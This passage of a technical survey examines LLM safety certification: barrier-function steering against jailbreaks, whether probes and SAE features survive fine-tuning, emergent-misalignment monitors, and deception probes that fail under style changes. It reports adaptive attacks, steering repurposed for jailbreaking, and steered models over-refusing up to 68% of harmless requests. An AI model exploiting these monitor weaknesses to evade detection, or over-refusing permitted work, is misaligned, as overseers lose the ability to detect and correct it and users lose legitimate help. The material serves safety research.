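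Their theorem also uses the slope of B instead of its next value. This works for a physical system whose controller acts continuously, because the controller can adjust as the slope changes. It can fail when the state moves a whole step at once. Let b(x) = 1 − x², with x = 0.5 and α = 1. Then b is 0.75 and its slope is −1, so the slope condition allows any movement up to 0.75. But moving by 0.75 gives x = 1.25, where b is about −0.56. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that a straight-line approximation is accurate over one step. Tran and colleagues consider this reasonable for small corrections, but they don't bound the error, and their barriers are curved by design.

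BarrierSteer performed better in tests than the theorem alone would suggest. Tran and colleagues tested it on 80 behaviours left out of the training data. The table shows how often attacks succeeded without and with BarrierSteer. The standard attacks are nine methods that also supplied the training data, while the adaptive attack searches for prompts that work against the defended model. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

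| Model | Standard attacks | Adaptive attack | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

SaP, the closest earlier method, uses linear boundaries. The standard attacks still succeeded 5% to 24% of the time against it, and it had little effect on the adaptive attack. It took at least 140 milliseconds for each token it corrected, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for BarrierSteer. With BarrierSteer, developers can add barriers for new kinds of harm without retraining the model. On Qwen2, combining 14 separately trained barriers reduced the rate of harmful responses to another set of prompts from 22.8% to 0.9%.

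The zero for Gemma is still weak evidence about rare failures, since even 80 independent trials without a successful attack would only rule out rates above about 3.7% at 95% confidence. The adaptive results better show what a determined attacker could do. The improvement on Gemma is uncertain because the 53% is the lowest result for any of the seven steering strengths tested, and its standard deviation between runs was 23 percentage points.

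The results depend on the strength setting, α. Tran and colleagues say they used α = 0.01 for their main results, but those results for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match the ones their appendix gives for α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than with no defence, and 61% of the time on Ministral.

Stronger steering also makes the models less useful. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 halved the adaptive attack's success rate to 13%, but the model then refused 60% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 28% without steering. With α = 1, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%. Qwen2's loss in mathematics was almost the same with α = 0.001, so weaker steering would not have avoided it. On Llama 2, prompt reminders to behave responsibly cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 2% without any control theory,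 but the model then refused 68% of the harmless requests.

### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A state can satisfy the barrier condition while staying just inside the safe set, where a small error could push it out. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) aims to guarantee a margin. It builds on *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, which treats a transformer's depth as continuous time and controls the model only through the first token's vector, a kind of adjustable prefix.

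Let b be the gap between a toxicity threshold and the toxicity score of the last token, and let ε be the smallest gap that the user will accept. Singh and colleagues use the function

V(b) = log(b / (b − ε))

V grows without limit as b approaches ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at b = 0.3, 2.4 at b = 0.11 and 4.6 at b = 0.101. V is a type of Lyapunov function, which engineers use to prove stability by showing that a quantity like energy must fall along every path. The controller makes V fall whenever b is below a target, here 0.3. If V stays finite, b cannot reach ε. The theorem also guarantees a stronger bound, that b never falls below its starting value or 0.3, whichever is smaller.

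The controller changes the first token, but b depends on the last token, which the change can reach only through attention. Similarly, a car's accelerator changes its speed immediately but its position only later. The controller therefore has to act before b gets close to the margin, and the theorem applies only if b isn't falling too fast at the start.

The correction also has to exist. In the earlier example, raising b by 0.3 took a correction of length 0.15 because the gradient had length 2. If the gradient had length 0.01, the correction would have length 30. Singh and colleagues exclude the states where the gradient vanishes, and they offer a guarantee only when the correction can be any size. The guarantee also requires the first token to have enough influence on the last. At any given state, this is true for almost every choice of attention weights, but the exceptional weights can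 differ from state to state. For a trained model, someone would therefore have to check the condition throughout the region in which the model operates, and verifiers can't yet prove claims of that kind for language models.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with one attention head and two tokens, each a point on a circle. They compared the method with an ordinary barrier filter that only has to keep b above 0.

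| Result | Ordinary barrier | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the threshold | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Trials that crossed the threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Trials that fell below the margin of 0.1 | not applicable | 1.3% |
| Average control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Crossed the threshold under a disturbance of up to 0.1 | 55% | 18% |

Some trials fell below the margin, although the theorem implies that none should have. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the program updates its correction at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous updates, but they haven't confirmed this. Under disturbance, the margin made crossings rarer but required about 56 times the control effort. The experiment used a circle, which produces no text, so it doesn't show how this much effort would affect a language model's answers. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed models.

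### Steering as feedback

Most steering methods push activations towards a target, such as the average activation on harmless text, without defining a safe set. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) show in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that several popular methods are proportional controllers, whose correction is a constant K times the current error. The error is the difference in average activation between examples with the desired behaviour and examples without it.

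A proportional controller normally leaves some error behind. Suppose each layer pushes the activation 0.2 away from the target and the controller removes half of the current error:

next error = error − 0.5 × error + 0.2

The error settles at 0.4, where the controller removes exactly as much as the layer adds. Raising K to 1.5 lowers this to about 0.13, though the error first swings back and forth around that value. If K is above 2, the swings grow and the error never settles.

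PID control, which factories have used for about a century, adds two terms. The integral term is proportional to the sum of all past errors. As long as any error remains, this sum keeps growing, until it supplies the whole 0.2 by itself and the error can fall to zero. By then the sum may be too large, so the activation overshoots. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces the overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues found, in a randomly initialised model with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B, that proportional steering left a lasting error, the integral term removed it after a large overshoot, and the derivative term made the overshoot smaller.

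They also report that PID steering outperformed earlier methods on language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found that PID steering often could not reduce toxicity as much as the competing method without making the text much less fluent.

An error of zero also supports only a weak safety claim, because the error is a difference between averages. If the activation is 1 above the target on one prompt and 1 below it on another, the average error is zero and the controller corrects neither. The controller also does not check whether its target is a good one. Nguyen and colleagues use their method for jailbreaking too, with harmless prompts as the target, so that the model treats harmful requests like harmless ones and answers them.

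Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, apply feedback to a different decision, namely which tokens to steer. Their controller, CLABS, may steer only a fixed share of tokens, since steering every token makes the text worse. It measures how well each activation matches the desired behaviour, and steers with a higher probability when the recent tokens have fallen short. To prove that this feedback is stable, they assume that the match sₜ follows a linear rule:

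sₜ₊₁ = φsₜ + (1 − φ)β₀ + gmₜ + noise

Here φ measures how much of the match carries over to the next token, β₀ is its level without steering, mₜ is 1 if the controller steers the token and 0 if it doesn't, and g is the effect of steering. The controller has a proportional gain κₚ, an integral gain κᵢ and a memory setting β. The theorem says that the feedback is stable if a = φ − gκₚ lies between 0 and 1 (excluding 1) and

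0 ≤ gκᵢ < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β

For example, with φ = 0.8, g = 0.5, κₚ = 0.4 and β = 0.1, a is 0.6 and gκᵢ can be anything below 30.4. The average error then converges to a fixed value and its fluctuations stay bounded. This value is proportional to 1/(1 − φ + g(κₚ + κᵢ)), so raising κᵢ from 0 to 0.4 reduces it by a third. The average error doesn't reach zero, because the controller gives old errors less weight over time.

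Eshraghi and colleagues describe the theorem as "not a worst-case guarantee for the full nonlinear decoding process". Even if the linear rule were exact, the theorem would not establish forward invariance, which means that a state starting in a given set never leaves it. The theorem limits the average error and the size of typical fluctuations, but a single large fluctuation could still produce a harmful sentence. This kind of stability is useful for a developer who wants a consistently polite chatbot, but a claim that a model never gives pathogen instructions requires forward invariance.

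### The learned safe set and real harm

If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the model give pathogen instructions while b stays at 0.2, the filter never acts, because every activation is in the safe set. The theorem still holds because it is about the value of b, not the model's output.

Such states are hard to rule out when b is learned from data. BarrierSteer's labels come from a classifier that Tran and colleagues also used to judge the final results. If this classifier labels some harmful answers safe, b learns to classify their activations as safe, and the evaluation counts the same mistakes as successes. The labels are also crude because they mark every token of an unsafe response as unsafe, including any harmless introduction. Tran and colleagues say the method gives no worst-case guarantee, because no finite dataset covers all possible answers and because later layers can still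 produce unsafe text from an activation that b classifies as safe.

A successful adaptive attack could therefore have kept the activation inside the learned set, pushed it so far outside that the correction was too weak, or exploited the layers after the correction. The published success rates don't distinguish between these cases. A reviewer could ask the developer to record b during every successful attack, which would show whether the barrier or the correction needs more work.

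A margin can make up for errors in b if someone can bound them. Singh and colleagues, for example, need a smooth classifier, so they allow developers to replace the original with a smooth copy. If the copy's score is always within 0.04 of the original's, then keeping the copy 0.1 below the threshold keeps the original at least 0.06 below it. But nobody has a similar bound on the difference between a toxicity score and actual harm, which is again a specification problem that a better controller doesn't solve.

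### Why barriers work better for cars

*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) gives a barrier function for a car that has to stay in its lane:

b(e) = (e_max² − e²)/(e_max² + e²)

Here e is the car's distance from its intended path and e_max is the largest distance allowed. If e_max is 1 metre, b is 0.6 at half a metre, 0 at 1 metre and negative beyond that. An engineer can measure e with a ruler, and anyone can check that b is negative exactly when the car is too far from its path. The engineer's model of the tyres or the road may be wrong, but the engineer can measure the error in test drives and set the margin accordingly.

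In some ways, a language model is easier to control than a car. The controller can read every activation exactly and change them all instantly, whereas a car's sensors are noisy and its brakes take time to work. The difficulty is knowing where to draw the boundary between safe and unsafe activations. Attackers look for mistakes in a chatbot's boundary, whereas road conditions aren't chosen to exploit mistakes in a car's.

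A developer could also simply stop the model and withhold any answer during which b became negative, as with the pathogen probe. This would guarantee that no released answer had passed through a state that b classifies as unsafe, without any assumptions about dynamics, slopes or the size of a correction. That is a stronger guarantee than BarrierSteer's theorem, though both cover only b's classifications, which may be wrong. With steering, the user may still get a useful answer, which matters if b often raises false alarms.

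## Whether features and circuits survive fine-tuning

BarrierSteer learns its safe set from the activations of one fixed model, and nearly every other result so far also concerns a single set of weights. But developers keep changing those weights by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, to teach it a skill, correct a fault or adapt it for a customer. If a certificate relies on a probe, a feature or a circuit, the certifier needs to know whether that evidence still applies to the updated model.

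### What an update can break

Suppose a model's activation along one direction is high when a user asks for pathogen instructions. The high value causes later layers to produce a refusal, and the developer has trained a probe that detects it and alerts a reviewer. After an update, the certifier has to check three things separately, because one can fail while another holds: whether the model still uses this mechanism, whether the old probe still detects it, and whether the old label, "pathogen request", still fits.

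| Effect of the update | Model still uses the value? | Old probe still reads it? | Old label still fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers stop responding to the value | No | Yes | Yes |
| The value moves to a different direction | Yes | No | Yes |
| The value also becomes high for ordinary biology questions | Yes | Yes | No |

If fine-tuning makes later layers stop responding to the value the probe reads, the probe still passes all its old tests while the model gives out instructions it used to refuse. If fine-tuning moves the value to a different direction, the model is as safe as before, but the probe no longer detects the value, and a reviewer could take this to mean that nobody is asking about pathogens. Catching both failures requires testing the model's behaviour as well as the probe.

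### Circuits before and after training

Early evidence suggested that mechanisms mostly survive fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) studied how models keep track of entities in a text, and Jain et al. (2024) analysed fine-tuning on artificial tasks. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai et al., 2026) summarises this work as finding that fine-tuning largely reuses and refines mechanisms the model already has.

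Features and circuits may not survive fine-tuning when the model learns something new. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) report in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that the neurons identified before fine-tuning on a new task "differ drastically" from those that govern the task afterwards. This is plausible, because a model that can't yet do a task has no working mechanism for it. A refusal circuit already exists before the update, so the older findings may apply to it. But fine-tuning could also teach the model a new route to an answer, which an analysis of the old refusal circuit would not reveal.

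Mechanisms can change much more when developers convert a model to a different way of generating text, such as from left-to-right generation to masked diffusion. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. The conversion removes the mask that hides later tokens. That mask keeps the processing of each token from depending on later ones, which is the one property that otherwise survives any amount of training.

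In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models with their converted versions. For each version and task, they used 500 prompts that both versions answered correctly to select the 1,000 connections that seemed to influence the answer most. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B and its converted version, Dream. Average depth is the layer around which the influential components are centred.

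| Task | Connections in common, out of 1,000 | Average depth before | Average depth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right name | about 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Comparing years | about 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Filling a gap in a text | about 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Countdown | about 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |

In the Countdown task, the model must combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, which requires planning ahead. After fine-tuning, almost none of the old connections remained among the top 1,000, and the computation moved to much earlier layers.

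The number of shared connections is hard to interpret by itself. In Mahale's study, circuits typically shared few connections even though only the analysts' settings differed. Kong and colleagues used the same settings for both versions, but the 1,000 connections are a summary rather than a complete circuit. The change in depth is better evidence, because it appeared in both pairs of models and remained when the researchers kept as few as 50 connections. On the task of finding the right name, removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of other connections at random left it at about 92%.

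Dream solved 48% of the Countdown problems, compared with 24% for the original model. A certifier who looked only at these scores would see an improvement and have no reason to suspect that an explanation of the original model was out of date. But conversion is an extreme update that changes the training objective, the data and the way the model generates text all at once, so the figures don't show how much an ordinary fine-tune would change a circuit.

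### Dictionaries that go stale

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute and labeling its features takes work, so developers would like to keep using the same SAE after fine-tuning a model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) tested what happens when they do. It fine-tuned four copies of Google's Gemma 3 1B, each on one task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, or calling software tools. It then applied SAEs trained on the original model to each copy's activations.

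Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The table compares each copy with the original at the end of training, first for the activations and then for the SAE's feature values.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging inferences | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
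| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations seem almost unchanged while the features change a lot, which may be partly due to how cosine similarity works. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once we subtract the part they share, (10, 0). These SAEs also subtract a fixed vector before computing features. Even for its similarity to fall to 0.96, an activation must move by at least 28% of its length.

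The fine-tunes also affected features that had nothing to do with the task. After training on inferences, 4 of the 10 features that Chopra examined at layer 22 concerned computer code, though with so few features this is only suggestive. The analysis selected the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change. For refusal training, it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the totals of 30 and 10 features that switched on or off just reflect the number of directions. Chopra relies on these totals to conclude that refusal training mainly affects early layers.

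An accurate SAE should give different values if the model itself has changed, so none of this shows that the SAE is now wrong. To find out, someone would have to check whether each feature still responds to the text its label describes and whether the model still uses that feature.

Gupte and colleagues came closer to answering this. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each on about 5 million tokens of text generated by the previous one. They also trained a parallel series on the same amount of real text, then applied an SAE from the original model to both series. In both model families, the SAE did worse on the models trained on generated text than on those trained on real text, and the gap grew over the generations. In Gemma, the gap was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. The gap measures only the extra damage from generated text, so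 a gap of zero would not mean that the SAE worked as well as it did on the original model.

A simplified, linear version of an SAE shows why an old dictionary gets worse. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary can keep only one. The activations vary most along one direction, with a variance of 9, and have a variance of 1 at right angles to it. A dictionary that follows the main direction loses 1. If training turns the main direction by 30 degrees and the dictionary stays where it was, it loses

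1 + (9 − 1) × sin²(30°) = 3

The extra loss of 2 comes entirely from the old dictionary, and retraining the dictionary removes it. In the experiments, training the SAE further on each new model largely restored the reconstruction.

Gupte and colleagues also tested the features by training classifiers on 35 tasks, such as recognising a text's language or topic. In Pythia, classifiers that could use all the features did about as well as in the real-text series, but those limited to the one, two or five most useful features did worse, even with the retrained SAE. The information was still there but spread across more features. In Gemma, retraining the SAE mostly fixed this too. Each series was run only once, so the difference between the models may be partly chance.

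Good reconstruction can hide this kind of damage. Suppose two features have the values (1, 0) for a pathogen request and (0, 1) for a cooking question. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but the pathogen request now gives (0.71, −0.71) and the cooking question gives (0.71, 0.71). An auditor who still watches only the first feature can no longer tell the requests apart. An SAE's features can't be negative, so this exact rotation wouldn't happen in one, but information can still spread across features in a similar way.

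### Following a feature through training

Another option is to train a new SAE on each version of the model and match the features. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) did this at seven points in the original training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, matching features whose activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training.

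The tokens these features respond to stabilized long before their directions in activation space did. Replacing the directions of the persistent features in the final Pythia-160M with their directions from step 1,000 of 143,000 raised the model's prediction loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features altogether (0.90). A feature's label can therefore stay correct while its earlier direction becomes useless, at least this early in training. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so feature directions may move much less.

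Rare features are a particular concern for safety. Among features present at step 1,000 of Pythia-160M's training, 43% of the quarter with the most varied activity survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the quarter with the least varied activity. The study also ignored any feature active on fewer than 0.5% of the sampled tokens, which would probably exclude a feature for pathogen requests. Because SAEs trained with different random seeds find different features, a feature may also lack a match even if the model hasn't changed. A certifier would need to train two SAEs on the same version of the model to measure how often this happens.

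### Old tools that kept working

The most encouraging result comes from OpenAI. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then looked for its cause with a single SAE of 2.1 million features, which they had trained on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data:

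1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and compare the average value of each feature.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that increased most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and keep the features that make it misbehave.
4. Subtract those directions in the misaligned models and check whether they behave better.

Of the ten remaining features, the one with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activation distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

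This experiment bears on all three questions. The old SAE still detected the feature, the texts that activate it matched the kind of misbehaviour, and subtracting it reduced the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The subtraction test is the most valuable because it tests the updated model itself.

The feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were incorrect, while measured misalignment was still 0%. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the examples were incorrect for health advice, and 75% for code. A certifier could treat the rise as a warning, but would also have to decide what to do about a model that shows it and never misbehaves in tests.

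Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and it was common. The fine-tuning was also brief, so they expected the model's internal representations to stay similar. They suggest that longer training might need other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features for two models.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) turned a similar idea into a monitor and measured its error rate. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by comparing activations under instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A statistical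 model then predicted how often the language model would give misaligned answers.

They calibrated this monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a checkpoint, a saved version of the model during training, as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones. When they used seven random directions instead, it missed 44% of the dangerous checkpoints. But the monitor gave little advance notice. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it first raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where misaligned answers first exceeded 6%, and in four it did so later.

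The main experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. The miss rate rose sharply under other conditions.

| Test conditions | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Same models and training method, new datasets | 1.8% |
| All weights trained, instead of LoRA | about 22% |
| A larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, without recalibration | 100% |
| The same larger model after recalibration | 16.4% |

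The monitor also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibration didn't make it reliable. It measures change since the start of training, so it may have little left to detect in such a model. A certificate based on this monitor would have to specify the model, the training method and the starting point it covers.

### A bound for probes

A simple inequality shows when a probe's answer must survive an update. A linear probe's score for an activation a is w·a + b, and here w has length 1. The margin is the score's distance from zero, where the answer changes. If an update moves the activation by δ, the score changes by w·δ, and

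|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is the distance the activation moves. With a margin of 0.8, the answer cannot flip if the activation moves by less than 0.8. If it moves by 1.2 directly against the probe, the score goes from 0.8 to −0.4 and the answer flips. In general, a movement of 1.2 flips the answer if it points within about 48 degrees of the direction that lowers the score.

A random movement almost never does this in a space with many dimensions. Gemma 3 1B's activations have 1,152, and a random movement of length 1.2 typically changes the score by only

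1.2 / √1,152 ≈ 0.035

The change would have to be about 23 times larger to use up the margin of 0.8. If fine-tuning moved activations at random, probes would be very durable.

But fine-tuning does not move activations at random. Training changes the weights to reduce errors on the training examples, so if many examples need the same change in output, many activations move in similar ways. Chopra subtracted the average movement and measured how the rest varied. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation, depending on the task. If the movements were random, no direction would account for even 1%. At layer 22, the largest share for any single direction was between 17% and 33%.

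The direction in which different fine-tuning runs commonly move a model can also be the one a safety probe measures. Nghiem and colleagues found that one combination of their seven traits explained 78.6% of the variation between fine-tuning runs, and the models mostly moved towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. A customer who trains a model to stop refusing is likewise changing the property that a refusal probe measures.

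Knowing the main direction of movement can tighten the bound. If an activation moves by 1.2 and 79% of the squared length of that movement lies along one known direction, it moves about 1.07 along that direction and 0.55 at right angles to it. The movement can flip a probe that reads the main direction, but not one exactly at right angles to it, because 0.55 is less than the margin of 0.8.

Margins may often be too small for either version of the bound to help. At layer 22 after the training on inferences, the average cosine similarity was 0.960. An activation with that similarity has moved by at least 28% of its length, so the simple bound covers it only if the probe's margin is larger than that. The bound also covers only one activation at a time, so covering a set of prompts would require limiting the movement for each one. It guarantees only that the probe gives the same answer as before,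 which may now be wrong if the update changes what the model does with the request.

### What to measure after each update

After an update, a developer can measure the old probe's score on any prompt directly, without having to bound how much it could have changed. A recertification rule could therefore rely mostly on measurements, as long as they test whether the model still uses the mechanism as well as whether the tool still works.

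| Measurement on the updated model | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The old SAE's reconstruction error | The dictionary is out of date | Information has spread across more features |
| Accuracy of each safety probe or feature on newly labelled examples | The tool no longer reads the concept, or the label no longer fits | The model no longer acts on what the tool reads |
| Steering or removing the feature or circuit | The model no longer depends on the mechanism | A new route to the same behaviour |
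| The original behavioural safety tests | The model refuses less, or refuses harmless requests | Behaviour that the test prompts don't trigger |

The rule should compare each new version with the certified version, not the previous one. If every update lowers a score by 0.2, each looks minor, but four of them use up a margin of 0.8. The rule should also require full recalibration when the developer changes the training method or the starting model, since these changes caused most of the trait monitor's failures.

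Another test could compare the mechanisms without describing them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of a model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They check whether the model's activations are closer to those of its variants or those of a second model. If the variants and the second model are each closer about half the time, the score is near 1, and the two models probably share a mechanism. If the variants are always closer, the score is 0.

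On the name-finding task, pairs of models within the GPT-2 family scored 0.73 on average and pairs within the Pythia family scored 0.92, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found different mechanisms in the two families. A developer could use the same score to compare a certified model with its update, but would first have to learn what scores harmless updates produce, because the main experiments compared different models, which varied in size even within a family. The developer would also need to find a circuit before running the test, and the test could easily miss a mechanism that acts only on rare prompts.

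### What nobody can yet promise in advance

A certificate that survived future updates would need a limit on their effects before anyone made them. Chen and colleagues offer a prediction. They train briefly on 1% of the new data at a hundredth of the normal learning rate, measure how each neuron's importance starts to change, and extrapolate to the end of training. If a neuron's importance is 0.1 now, and the estimated rates of change at the start and end of the update are 0.2 and 0.4, the predicted importance is

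0.1 + ½ × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.4

This method helps developers choose which parts of a model to train, but its error has no guaranteed limit. Gupte and colleagues derive exact limits on how much worse an old dictionary performs on an updated model, but only for linear dictionaries, and calculating these limits requires the updated model's activations.

A developer could limit how much fine-tuning changes the weights, but a guaranteed bound on the effect would loosen at every layer, as the bounds in compact proofs do. If each of Gemma 3 1B's 26 layers could enlarge a small change by 50%, the change could grow by a factor of about 38,000.

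Freezing layers is more promising. If the developer never changes the weights up to and including the layer that a probe reads, every text produces the same activations there as before, apart from possible rounding differences, so the old probe gives the same scores however much the later layers are trained. But those later layers can still learn to ignore the value that the probe reads, so freezing doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse the requests it refused before.

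When an update changes all the layers, none of these methods can put an upper bound in advance on how far even one activation will move. A certifier can therefore approve a particular version of a model and require new tests after each update, but has no basis yet for approving the versions that customers will make by fine-tuning it themselves.

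## Whether activation monitors hold when the inputs change

A model's inputs will change as users raise new topics and write longer prompts, even if the developer never updates the model. An activation monitor is a probe that runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Like the learned safe sets of barrier methods, the monitor is trained on examples, so a certifier needs to know how it performs on inputs unlike them.

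### How a deception probe works

Much of the recent evidence concerns probes for deception, which the text of an answer may not reveal. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the usual way to train one:

1. Take about 200 simple factual statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Feed each statement to the model twice as if it were the model's own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
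3. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five, and average them.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell which instruction the model received.

The statement is the same both times, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations. Dropping the last five tokens stops the probe from learning whether the statement is true, because at "The blue whale is the", the model hasn't yet reached "largest" or "smallest".

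Researchers usually score such a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random deceptive answer gets a higher score S⁺ than the score S⁻ of a random honest one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Suppose a probe scores two deceptive answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.5 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive.

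### A change of style

Earlier deception probes had an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tests whether such results hold when the style of the answers changes. Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, using 1,000 factual questions that each model answered under honest and deceptive instructions. The models then answered in eight styles, including pirate, poet and formal academic.

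| Model | AUROC, ordinary answers | AUROC, average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

The probe did no better than chance on the largest model. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe has learned.

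Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested new probes on the other four. The new probes scored 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model, and Kumar concludes that the original failure came from narrow training data. But the new 27B probe also read a different layer. On the four unseen styles, a 27B probe without the extra training data scored 0.485 at the old layer and 0.921 at the new one. Most of the recovery on the 27B model therefore came with the change of layer, and the extra styles added the remaining 0.062.

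It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the right answer despite instructions to lie. In the two models that Kumar checked, the probe detected these examples as reliably as real lies, so it may only detect the instruction. A certifier worried about hidden objectives needs a probe that works when nobody has told the model to deceive.

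The probe for the 27B model scored 0.147 on a dataset in which the model's answers contradict its own estimated beliefs. Reversing its scores would give 0.853, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new kind to know to reverse them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a more extreme case in probes that detect whether a statement is true. Probes trained only on contexts where the model complied scored near zero, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The activations still contained the information, but the probes trained on the narrower data had learned the wrong direction.

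Some probes do transfer well. *Rift* (2026) reports that a lie detector built on Qwen also works on two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and in other languages. Those models have at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they had again been told to lie.

### One probe or several

If deception takes several forms, one direction in a model's activations may not detect them all. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They therefore wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

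| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 | |
| One universal probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each matched probe after seeing its results. Picking the best of 16 scores raises the average even if the probes differ only by chance. But when the researchers split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matched probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. So matching seems to help, but the developer has to know in advance what kind of deception to look for, and a certificate would have to specify it.

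Probes trained on examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The difficulty is finding a good direction without examples from the new setting. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) treat this as choosing a subspace, meaning a small set of directions that the probe may use.

For example, suppose deception in the training data raises an activation by 1 along a general direction and by 3 along a direction for theatrical language. A probe that weights the directions in those proportions relies mostly on the theatrical one. In a business report, deception might raise the activation by 1 along the general direction and lower it by 1 along the theatrical one. The probe's score then changes by 1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2, so it rates the deceptive report as more honest than an honest one. If the probe could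 use only the general direction, with the same weight of 1, its score would correctly rise by 1.

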